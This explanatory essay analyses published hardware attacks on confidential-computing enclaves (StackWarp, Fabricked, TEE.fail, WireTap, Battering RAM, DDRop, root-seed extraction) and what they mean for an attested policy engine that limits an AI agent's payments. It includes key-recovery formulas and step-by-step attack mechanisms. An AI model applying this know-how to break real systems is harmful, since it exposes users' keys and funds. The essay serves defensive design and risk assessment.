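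In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) showed that a hypervisor can shift the stack pointer inside a protected virtual machine. AMD processors contain a circuit, the stack engine, that keeps a running total of small changes to the pointer so that the processor doesn't have to update it at every step. An undocumented setting switches the circuit off. When hyperthreading is on, a processor core runs two programs at once but fails to coordinate this setting between them. If the hypervisor changes the setting from one side of the core, the total can get stuck, and the processor can later apply it all at once to the pointer of the program on the other side. The researchers could choose the size of the shift, up to 640 bytes at a time, without reading any of the victim's memory.

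They demonstrated four attacks:

| Target | What the attacker gained | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH, a remote login program | Login without the password | 7 of 10 |
| sudo, a Linux tool for administrator commands | Administrator rights | 16 of 20 |
| Intel's cryptography library | An RSA private key | 49 of 100 |
| Linux kernel | Control of the virtual machine's kernel | 10 of 10 |

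Failed attempts didn't crash the virtual machine, so an attacker could try again. The kernel result is weaker evidence than the others because that test ran on a Ryzen processor that the researchers list as unable to run protected virtual machines. The sudo and kernel attacks assume that the attacker can already run an ordinary program inside the virtual machine, as a hijacked agent might.

The OpenSSH attack is the most relevant to a policy engine. OpenSSH's password check returns 0 for a wrong password, and the calling code treats any other value as success. During the check, a smaller function looks up the user's stored password and returns a nonzero value. Zhang and colleagues shifted the stack pointer just before this function finished, so the program skipped the comparison of the entered and stored passwords, and the calling code took the leftover nonzero value for success.

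Suppose a policy engine's payment check returns 0 for a refusal, and an agent asks to pay 50,000 dollars, five times the limit. If the host makes the engine skip the comparison and use a leftover nonzero value, the engine signs an approval. The rules are unchanged, the measurement is correct and the signature is genuine. With a side channel, the host could only have learned that the engine had refused. An auditor who reran the rules on the logged requests could find the false approval, but only after the money had been sent.

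Nobody appears to have tried StackWarp on a policy engine, and a careful design could make the attack harder. The engine could accept only one long, specific value as approval, so a leftover value would almost never match. AMD's shadow stack, which keeps a protected copy of return addresses, would detect a skipped function. It wouldn't detect the sudo attack, which changed data without altering return addresses. Constant-time code, the main defence against side channels, doesn't protect against StackWarp.

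StackWarp can also expose a signing key, because RSA software often computes a signature in two halves to save time. The public modulus is $N = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are secret primes, and the software computes one half modulo $p$ and the other modulo $q$. If a fault spoils only the half for $p$, the faulty signature $\hat{S}$ still agrees with the correct signature $S$ modulo $q$. Then $q$ divides $S - \hat{S}$ and $p$ does not, so

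$$\gcd(S - \hat{S},\ N) = q$$

and one division gives $p$ as well. The attacker needs a correct and a faulty signature on the same message. An engine that verifies every signature before releasing it would withhold the faulty one, unless the host managed to make it skip that check too.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. AMD first released them in mid-2025, before the researchers published in January 2026. Switching off hyperthreading also prevents the attack. Ruiyi Zhang told The Hacker News that operators should consider doing so temporarily for machines with particularly high integrity requirements. The researchers ran the same search on an Intel Xeon with TDX and found crashes but nothing they could exploit.

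### An Intel flaw with the same result as Fabricked

Intel also had a problem with debug mode. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) reports on a joint review by Google and Intel. Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another server, for example so the operator can repair the first. The receiving server has to import the virtual machine's fixed attributes, including whether the host may migrate or debug it.

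A malicious host could change these attributes after Intel's trusted firmware checked them but before it used them. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers said the host could turn a migratable machine into a debuggable one and then access its entire decrypted state. Migration can happen long after a user has attested the machine, so a policy engine's keys and rules could already be in memory. Intel published patches for this flaw (CVE-2025-30513) and four others on 10 February 2026.

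Intel (2026) rated the advisory "high". AMD gave Fabricked 5.9 out of 10. It gave StackWarp 3.2 (low) under one version of the standard scoring system and 4.6 (medium) under a newer one. These differences are a poor measure of the danger to a policy engine, because the scores are lower when an attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense for an ordinary server, where an administrator has little left to gain, but an enclave is supposed to keep the administrator out.

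AMD also seems to understate the damage. It scored Fabricked as causing no loss of confidentiality, although debug mode lets the host read all of a virtual machine's memory. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* say the flaw compromises confidentiality and integrity.

### Why a patched processor gets a new key

A host that wants to use any of these attacks has an incentive not to install the patch. Users therefore need proof of the firmware version, which AMD provides by tying the attestation key to that version.

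Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses. Code permanently built into the chip hashes the seed repeatedly, which produces a chain of values

$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{i-1} = \text{Hash}(s_i)$$

and firmware with version number $v$ receives only $s_v$. The real scheme repeats this for several layers, so that the final key depends on the versions of the secure processor's bootloader, its SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode.

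Suppose an attacker breaks into version 5 and steals $s_5$. He can hash it to get $s_4$, $s_3$ and so on, but he can't reverse the hash to get $s_6$. When AMD releases version 6, an updated chip derives a new attestation key from $s_6$, and AMD certifies that key for version 6. A verifier that requires version 6 will reject anything the attacker signs. The original SEV had a single permanent key for each chip, so a key stolen through old firmware remained useful after every update.

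This also limits the damage from Fabricked. The attack can falsify the measurement in a report, but the secure processor still signs with the key for its actual firmware. If that firmware is unpatched, a verifier that requires the patched version rejects the report.

AMD publishes the minimum values to require, in hexadecimal:

| Processor series | SEV-SNP firmware, against Fabricked | Microcode, against StackWarp |
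|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 1D, with mitigation bit 4 | DE (Milan) or 47 (Milan-X) |
| EPYC 8004 | 1C | None given |
| EPYC 9004 | 1C | 56 (Genoa), 51 (Genoa-X) or 1B (Bergamo) |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 51 (Turin) or 4E (Turin Dense) |

The numbers aren't comparable across models, so a verifier has to identify the processor before it applies a minimum. Intel calls its similar system TCB recovery. Its *Platform Security Guidance* lists the February 2026 update as number 21.

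### The stolen root seed on EPYC Milan

The arrangement depends on keeping the root seed secret. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract it from EPYC Milan (7003 series) processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. Earlier researchers had needed physical access so they could disturb the processor's power supply.

The attack starts by loading old firmware onto the secure processor. That firmware exposes a flaw, which AMD disclosed in 2021, that lets the attacker run his own code there. AMD can't repair the flaw because it lies in the chip's permanent code, and nothing prevents a Milan chip from loading the old firmware. AMD instead raised the version number of later firmware, so that anyone who loaded the old version would get only an old key. Shen and Qin agree that this worked against the 2021 flaw alone.

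They then found that the chip stops firmware from reading the root seed but not from writing to the fuses that hold it, or to the fuses that determine whose firmware the chip trusts. By overwriting the trust fuses, an attacker can make the chip accept his own firmware as version 255. The chip then gives that firmware $s_{255}$, which is the root seed itself. Shen and Qin also describe a way to deduce the seed by overwriting individual fuses and observing how the attestation key changes.

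Anyone with the root seed can compute $s_v$ for every version and sign reports for any firmware, including firmware that AMD hasn't released yet. Meeting the minimum values for the 7003 series then no longer proves that a server is patched. A host with the seed could leave a Milan server open to Fabricked and StackWarp and still present a report showing that it had both patches. It could even run the policy engine outside any enclave and forge its report.

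Each chip has its own seed, but an attacker may need to break only one. A verifier that accepts any genuine AMD processor will accept reports forged with that chip's key, wherever the software really runs. A verifier that accepts only a cloud provider's own chips will reject reports forged with an outsider's broken Milan chip, but this doesn't protect against the provider or an intruder who controls its servers. Some providers load their own attestation keys onto AMD chips. Shen and Qin say these keys are no better protected, because the chip's own key secures their delivery.

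Shen and Qin reported the fuse attack to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its expert didn't believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. This is a poor answer, because AMD's earlier remedy worked only as long as old firmware couldn't reach the root seed, and Shen and Qin had just shown that it could.

Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check the firmware again after decrypting it, which blocks the first step of the attack. The researchers tested only Milan, so it's unclear whether the fuses in newer chips have the same weakness. If they do, another flaw that lets attackers run code on the secure processor could expose the seeds in those chips too.

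### What a verifier has to do

A company that relies on an attested policy engine should stop accepting Milan processors where the host is a serious threat. Shen and Qin propose write protection for the fuses and changes to the built-in code, but AMD can't rewrite that code in chips it has already sold. If AMD learns that someone has extracted a particular chip's seed, it can revoke that chip's certificates, and verifiers that check for revocations will reject the forged reports. Revocation is only a partial substitute because an attacker can keep the extraction secret.

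On newer processors, the verifier has to enforce the minimum versions and raise them whenever the manufacturer publishes new ones. Even an attentive customer may have to wait for those values. AMD added the minimum microcode values for StackWarp to its advisory on 27 February 2026, six weeks after disclosure and more than seven months after the first patches. Operators can also be slow to update. Debian's *CVE-2025-29943* lists the AMD microcode packages in its bookworm and trixie releases as still vulnerable, so a server that gets its microcode only from those packages would lack the fix.

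An attestation report can also show whether a virtual machine started with AMD's SMT protection, which keeps the core's other thread idle while the machine runs. This protection should block StackWarp, but the researchers couldn't test it because the standard Linux hypervisor didn't support it yet. Under TDX, a company that doesn't need live migration can refuse machines that permit it.

One check at start-up isn't enough, because a manufacturer may disclose a new flaw while the engine is running. In the supplier example, the key service could issue a bank credential that expires after a day and require a fresh report before issuing a new one. It shouldn't extend the old credential, because a malicious host might have copied it. Within a day of the company raising its minimum versions, an unpatched engine would be unable to make payments.

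None of this helps before a patch exists. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and the first server update came out on 26 November. For those 115 days, no minimum version could have excluded a vulnerable machine. The researchers point out that cloud providers, though they are the potential attackers, have to hear about such flaws before their customers do so that they can install the patches.

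## TEE.fail and DDRop: attacks through physical access to memory

Requiring patched firmware does not stop an attacker who can open the server and attach a device to its memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. In September 2026, a group from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which drops writes to memory so that the processor reads old data as if it were current. An attacker who steals an attestation key can pass off a fake policy engine as the real one, and dropped writes could leave a real engine with an outdated record of what an agent has spent.

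Both attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. A cloud provider already has that control and owns the building, so a dishonest employee only has to get past the provider's own security.

### How TEE.fail reads a key from encrypted memory

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic between processor and memory on servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Both use DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Earlier work had put the price of equipment for recording this traffic at about 170,000 dollars. Theirs cost under 1,000 dollars because they adapted outdated second-hand lab instruments.

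The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic on both Intel and AMD servers, so an attacker can recognise repeated data. This helps the attacker whenever a program handles secret values from a small set, as digital signature software often does.

To sign a message, the software picks a secret one-time number $k$ and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. For speed, it splits $k$ into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table of precomputed results. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary that matched the table's entries to their ciphertexts. They then observed the ciphertext at each step to recover $k$ piece by piece.

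The signature itself consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$. If $h$ is the hash of the message, $d$ the private key and $n$ a public constant of the curve, the standard signature formula is

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r\,d) \bmod n$$

and therefore

$$d = r^{-1}(s\,k - h) \bmod n$$

Everything on the right is public except $k$, so an attacker who learns $k$ for a single signature can calculate the private key. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because a repeated value still produces a repeated ciphertext.

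On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for any code on any computer. Intel's verification software rated the machine "UpToDate", its best status.

Updating the firmware to get a new key is the remedy for software flaws, but it fails here because an interposer also works on the updated machine. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

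AMD's processors protect their attestation keys better than Intel's do. *TEE Anchor* points out that Intel's keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them. On AMD, the secure processor signs the attestation reports, and Chuang and colleagues don't claim to have taken its key. They did recover OpenSSL signing keys, the kind a policy engine would use to sign its approvals, from a confidential virtual machine on Zen 5. That processor supports Ciphertext Hiding, but the feature didn't prevent the attack because the interposer reads ciphertext directly off the memory bus.

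The attack takes three minutes by one account and about 15 by another, and either would fit into a routine maintenance visit. The first figure comes from a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The second comes from the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual.

### Forged reports on BuilderNet, Nvidia GPUs and Secret Network

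Chuang and colleagues tested their stolen keys on a non-production copy of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, so no user lost money. Whoever sees the pending transactions can profit by trading ahead of them, so BuilderNet runs in TDX enclaves to hide them from its own operators. With forged TDX reports, a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's check. A verifier that compared the measurements with expected values would have rejected that report, but the forger could just as easily have entered the expected values.

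They also attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. Applications built with dstack can use Nvidia's confidential GPUs, which produce their own attestation reports. The researchers presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, as in relay attacks on attested connections. Two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without enclave protection. A user who relied on these checks to keep prompts private would have sent them to an ordinary computer.

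A month before TEE.fail, an attack called WireTap exploited the same weakness in DDR4, the previous generation of memory. It also cost under 1,000 dollars and yielded an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers demonstrated attacks on four blockchain networks. One was the test network of Secret Network, which runs programs on encrypted data and shares a master secret among its nodes. The researchers used a forged report to join as a trusted node and receive the secret.

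Chuang and colleagues got Secret's master key another way, without forging a report, by using one node's private key that they read directly from its enclave's memory. Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have prevented this attack, because the application's own keys are in the same memory.

According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers proposed defences including nondeterministic encryption, more randomness in each encrypted block, and faster memory buses. Speed turned out to be a weak defence, because the TEE.fail researchers could still record traffic on DDR5, which is faster than DDR4, after slowing the bus down.

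### From Battering RAM to DDRop

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM, disclosed at about the same time as WireTap, changes what the processor reads. Its interposer makes two different addresses refer to the same location in DDR4 memory, so an attacker can use one address to copy or replace encrypted data that belongs to the other. Keysight (2025) reports that the device cost under 50 dollars and let researchers read and write SGX memory at will and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. DDR5 uses a different command format that makes this technique impractical.

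*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to interfere with DDR5. The attack uses a board that causes a transmission error, which makes the memory module discard a write, and blocks the signal that would have alerted the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. The parts cost 159 dollars per device for a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the board runs at the memory's full speed, so checking for a slow bus would not detect it.

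| Attack | Memory | Approximate cost | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes |

The most serious results are on Intel TDX. In TDX, Intel's trusted firmware controls each virtual machine's page tables, which determine what physical memory the machine can reach. When the firmware adds a page to these tables, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so whatever the attacker wrote there earlier becomes part of the table. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory, and this step worked every time.

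De Meulemeester and colleagues used that access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode by scrambling its encrypted settings, as Fabricked does on AMD. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of working. They then copied the memory and restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation status never changed.

The researchers also forged a launch measurement. The attacker starts a virtual machine running software of their choice, overwrites its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program, and requests a report. Intel's firmware then signs the false measurement with the machine's genuine key.

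Both attacks work in Intel's default memory protection mode, logical integrity. A stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents the debug attack but not the forged measurement. It adds a 29-bit integrity value to the encryption (Intel, 2026), so a change made with the wrong key has only about a 1 in 537 million ($2^{29}$) chance of matching that value. This protects the victim's settings. An attacker forging a measurement, however, changes the record of their own virtual machine using that machine's key, so the integrity value is correct.

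The stronger mode is worth having for a company that relies on an attested policy engine, because it stops the host from using debug mode to read the engine's signing key. However, the host can still get a genuine signature on a false measurement.

The results on AMD are less severe. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on SEV-SNP, but they claim to have forged attestation only on TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as "more limited". But AMD's memory lacks the same guarantee that Intel's lacks, so these results are weak evidence that AMD is safe.

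### A spending limit that loses count

The missing guarantee is freshness, which means that data read from memory is the latest version written. SEV-SNP's ownership table stops the hypervisor from putting back an old page by ordinary means, but the processor checks the table before a write leaves for memory, so the table cannot stop an interposer that acts afterwards.

Suppose a policy engine lets an agent spend 1,000 dollars and keeps the running total in memory. The total starts at 0. The agent pays 900, and the engine records 900. If an attacker restores the old value of 0, the engine reads it as current and permits another 1,000. The agent has then spent 1,900 dollars under a limit of 1,000. In general, if the limit is $L$, the true total $s$ and the restored value $s'$, the spending can reach

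$$s + (L - s')$$

and the attacker can repeat the trick.

This is an inference from how DDRop works, and nobody has demonstrated it on a policy engine. The attacker would have to find where the total is stored. He would also have to make the processor write it to memory and read it back, because processors keep recently used data in their caches. On a machine in Intel's default mode he would not need this attack, since debug mode would give him the engine's key. In the stronger mode the attack could still matter, because the engine itself wrote the old total with the right key and at the same address, so the old integrity value would match.

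Processors can guarantee freshness, and Intel's original SGX for personal computers did. The usual method gives each block of memory a version number that changes with every write. A second layer of numbers protects the first, a third protects the second, and so on up to a single value inside the processor, where no interposer can reach it. If an attacker restores an old block, its version number no longer matches the layer above.

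Every extra layer slows memory access. If each number covers eight below it and a block is 64 bytes, 512 megabytes needs 8 layers and a terabyte needs 12. Chuang and colleagues say Intel dropped these protections to expand encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Whole virtual machines need that space, so the expansion made enclaves convenient for running AI agents, but dropping the protections removed the defence against DDRop.

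Even without an interposer, a malicious hypervisor can make the secure processor read outdated memory, according to a report described in AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*.

### Rollback after a restart

A restart creates the same problem without any attack on memory. The engine loses its running total when the machine stops, so it has to save the total to a disk that the host controls. The host can then restart the machine at any time and supply an older encrypted copy of the total, which is called a rollback.

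The standard defence is a monotonic counter, one that only goes up, like the counter that protects Omega's log. Suppose the counter stands at 41 when the agent requests a payment. The engine should proceed in this order:

1. It raises the counter to 42.
2. It saves the new total in an encrypted file, together with the number 42.
3. It approves the payment.

After a restart, the engine compares the number in the file with the counter. If the host supplies the file numbered 41, the engine refuses to continue.

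The engine must save the total before it approves the payment. Otherwise, the host could stop the machine right after each approval, and the payment would never count toward the total. But if the power fails between steps 1 and 2, the newest file will have the number 41 and the counter will stand at 42. The engine can't distinguish this accident from a rollback, so somebody has to check the true total with the bank before payments resume.

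The counter also has to be kept somewhere the host can't reset it. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that includes such counters, but these counters are slow and wear out after a limited number of writes. A cloud provider's virtual TPM is software, so a customer who uses it is often trusting the provider again. Enclaves on several other machines could store the latest number together, as long as no single attacker controls most of them.

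A monotonic counter protects a saved file from rollback, but it doesn't ensure that a running engine reads current data from memory. The engine could check the counter before every payment, but the result would pass through the same memory that DDRop can interfere with. A better option for payments is for the bank to keep the running total and enforce the limit itself. Rolling back the engine's records then wouldn't let an attacker spend more than the limit.

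### The dispute over scope

Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to withstand these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on WireTap and Battering RAM, for which Intel declined to issue an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It cites a 2021 Intel paper stating that the encryption had no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop.

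De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list three groups that could install an interposer: insiders with access to the racks, such as technicians and contractors; suppliers who tamper with a server or memory module before delivery; and governments that compel access. Installing the interposer takes only one brief visit, and the attacker then does everything else in software.

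Chuang and colleagues note that manufacturers designed server enclaves for data centres and left physical security to the operator, but many applications use the enclaves to avoid trusting the operator. They write in their poster, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

The manufacturers did document the exclusion, but it removes much of the benefit for a customer who bought an enclave to keep the operator out. It also doesn't fully explain their decisions about what to fix. AMD released firmware fixes for the attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack also requires physical access and lies outside the SEV-SNP threat model. Interposer attacks differ because fixing them would require new hardware.

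The likelihood of a physical attack depends on where the server is housed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, with comparable protection at Amazon and Microsoft. Several people would have to know about an interposer attack there, and one of them might report it. The essay describes legal pressure on the provider as a quieter threat, and cites more than 11,000 national security letters, which are secret US government demands for records, in 2023. That figure is a poor measure of the danger to an enclave because the letters cover customer records, not the contents of a server's memory. Still, strong physical security doesn't entitle a provider to refuse a valid court order.

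The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as calling it a bad idea to remove the host from the set of trusted parties. In her view, the technology is useful because it makes compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger claim that the technology keeps the provider out.

### Can a server detect an interposer when it starts?

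Start-up checks work against some devices. In 2024, the BadRAM attack used about 10 dollars of equipment to make two addresses on a memory module lead to the same location, which broke SEV-SNP attestation. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) lists a check for such duplicate addresses as a countermeasure that Intel and AMD have both deployed.

Battering RAM evaded the start-up checks by redirecting addresses only after they had finished. DDRop doesn't create duplicate addresses, so a check for them would not detect it. A broader test, which writes values to memory and reads them back, would presumably also pass if the board dropped no writes until the test was over. Repeating the test while the server runs would make the attack harder, but the board could let the test's own writes through.

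Physical inspection seems more promising, since the board has to be in the slot. A company that owns its servers and can open them can check for itself, but a cloud customer has to trust what the provider reports.

### Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor

An ordinary attestation report identifies the code and the type of processor but not the machine's location. Rezabek and colleagues write in their October 2025 paper on Proof of Cloud that a dishonest operator can run an enclave on a machine at home, and its reports will look the same as those from a guarded data centre. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and according to the Ritual essay, anyone could run it in a basement and get an attestation like Google's.

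Rezabek and colleagues add a statement from the cloud provider. Their design uses two reports on the same virtual machine, one from the enclave and one from a TPM that the provider has certified. Both contain measurements of the software the machine started. The user checks both signatures and then confirms that the measurements match. This is meant to stop an attacker from combining an enclave report from his own machine with a TPM report from the provider's. The researchers proved this property in a mathematical model and built a prototype on Intel TDX servers at Google Cloud. SEV-SNP can't yet support the design because it measures software only at launch.

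TEE Anchor, which Ao Sakurai of Acompany proposed in September 2026, is simpler. The organisation that owns a server signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. A user verifies the attestation report as usual and then checks that the processor's identifier matches the certificate. An attacker who extracts a key from their own processor cannot use it to pose as the organisation, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different identifier. If a server is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

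The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The TPM reports in the other design take 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to figures Sakurai cites. TEE Anchor also works with AMD and, in emulation, with Arm. Intel's similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, covers only Intel processors.

Both designs prevent an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one in a data centre, but neither protects against the data centre's own staff. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, and Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack. That may be true of the company, but a technician with a 159-dollar board has different incentives.

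The certificate also shows who registered a processor but not what happened to it before registration. A supplier could extract a server's attestation key before delivering the server to an honest company. Once the company registered the processor, the supplier could use the key to sign reports elsewhere that matched the new certificate. TEE Anchor proposes resetting the machine's attestation identity on arrival, which Intel's SGX Factory Reset allows. Intel's scheme relies on an identifier that changes with the reset, so certificates issued earlier stop working. Sakurai leaves resettable identifiers for TEE Anchor to future work.

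A separate project, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations for organisations that don't trust one another. Members check a machine's location in person and vote on whether to add it. This makes it harder for one organisation to lie about a location, but someone has to visit every server. The Alliance also plans to add cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but neither was in use when the Ritual essay appeared.

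These schemes make sense for the company that pays its suppliers through an agent if it trusts its cloud provider's physical security and wants protection from the provider's software or a remote intruder. If it doesn't trust the provider at all, it needs servers in a building it controls.

### The case against anonymous operators

Physical attacks do the most damage to networks that let anyone join. Some blockchain projects accepted any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it was and whoever owned it. An anonymous operator has unlimited time with the hardware, no guards to get past, and little reputation to lose. WireTap therefore recommends that networks require further permission before they trust a node.

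The argument is especially strong for secrets. Suppose each of $N$ operators has an independent probability $q$ of attacking his own machine, and every machine holds the same secret. The probability that at least one operator steals it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

With $q = 0.05$, that comes to 5 per cent for one operator and 64 per cent for 20. Secret Network had this weakness because one node was enough to get the master key.

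If 20 operators run the same computation and users compare the answers, a single honest operator can expose a false answer. A policy engine could use this by having several operators check each payment and the bank pay only if all of them sign. A thief with one engine's key could not then get the bank to pay, but each operator would still see the payment details.

But comparing answers works only if the operators are different people. Someone with one stolen Intel key can forge reports for any number of machines and pose as all 20 operators. A network that admits members based only on a report can't detect this, so it needs another way to verify the operators' identities.

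According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them. The essay proposes reopening membership to anyone with a certificate from a hosting company. One reader objected that this amounts to giving up on enclaves and trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the hosting company closes the gap left by the hardware, but conceded that the proposal concentrates trust in a few companies and leaves their governments' power over them intact.

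An enclave in a guarded building still protects against a remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor. But until manufacturers sell server processors that guarantee memory freshness and encrypt the same data differently each time, a user who relies on an attestation report must also trust the physical security around the machine that signed it.
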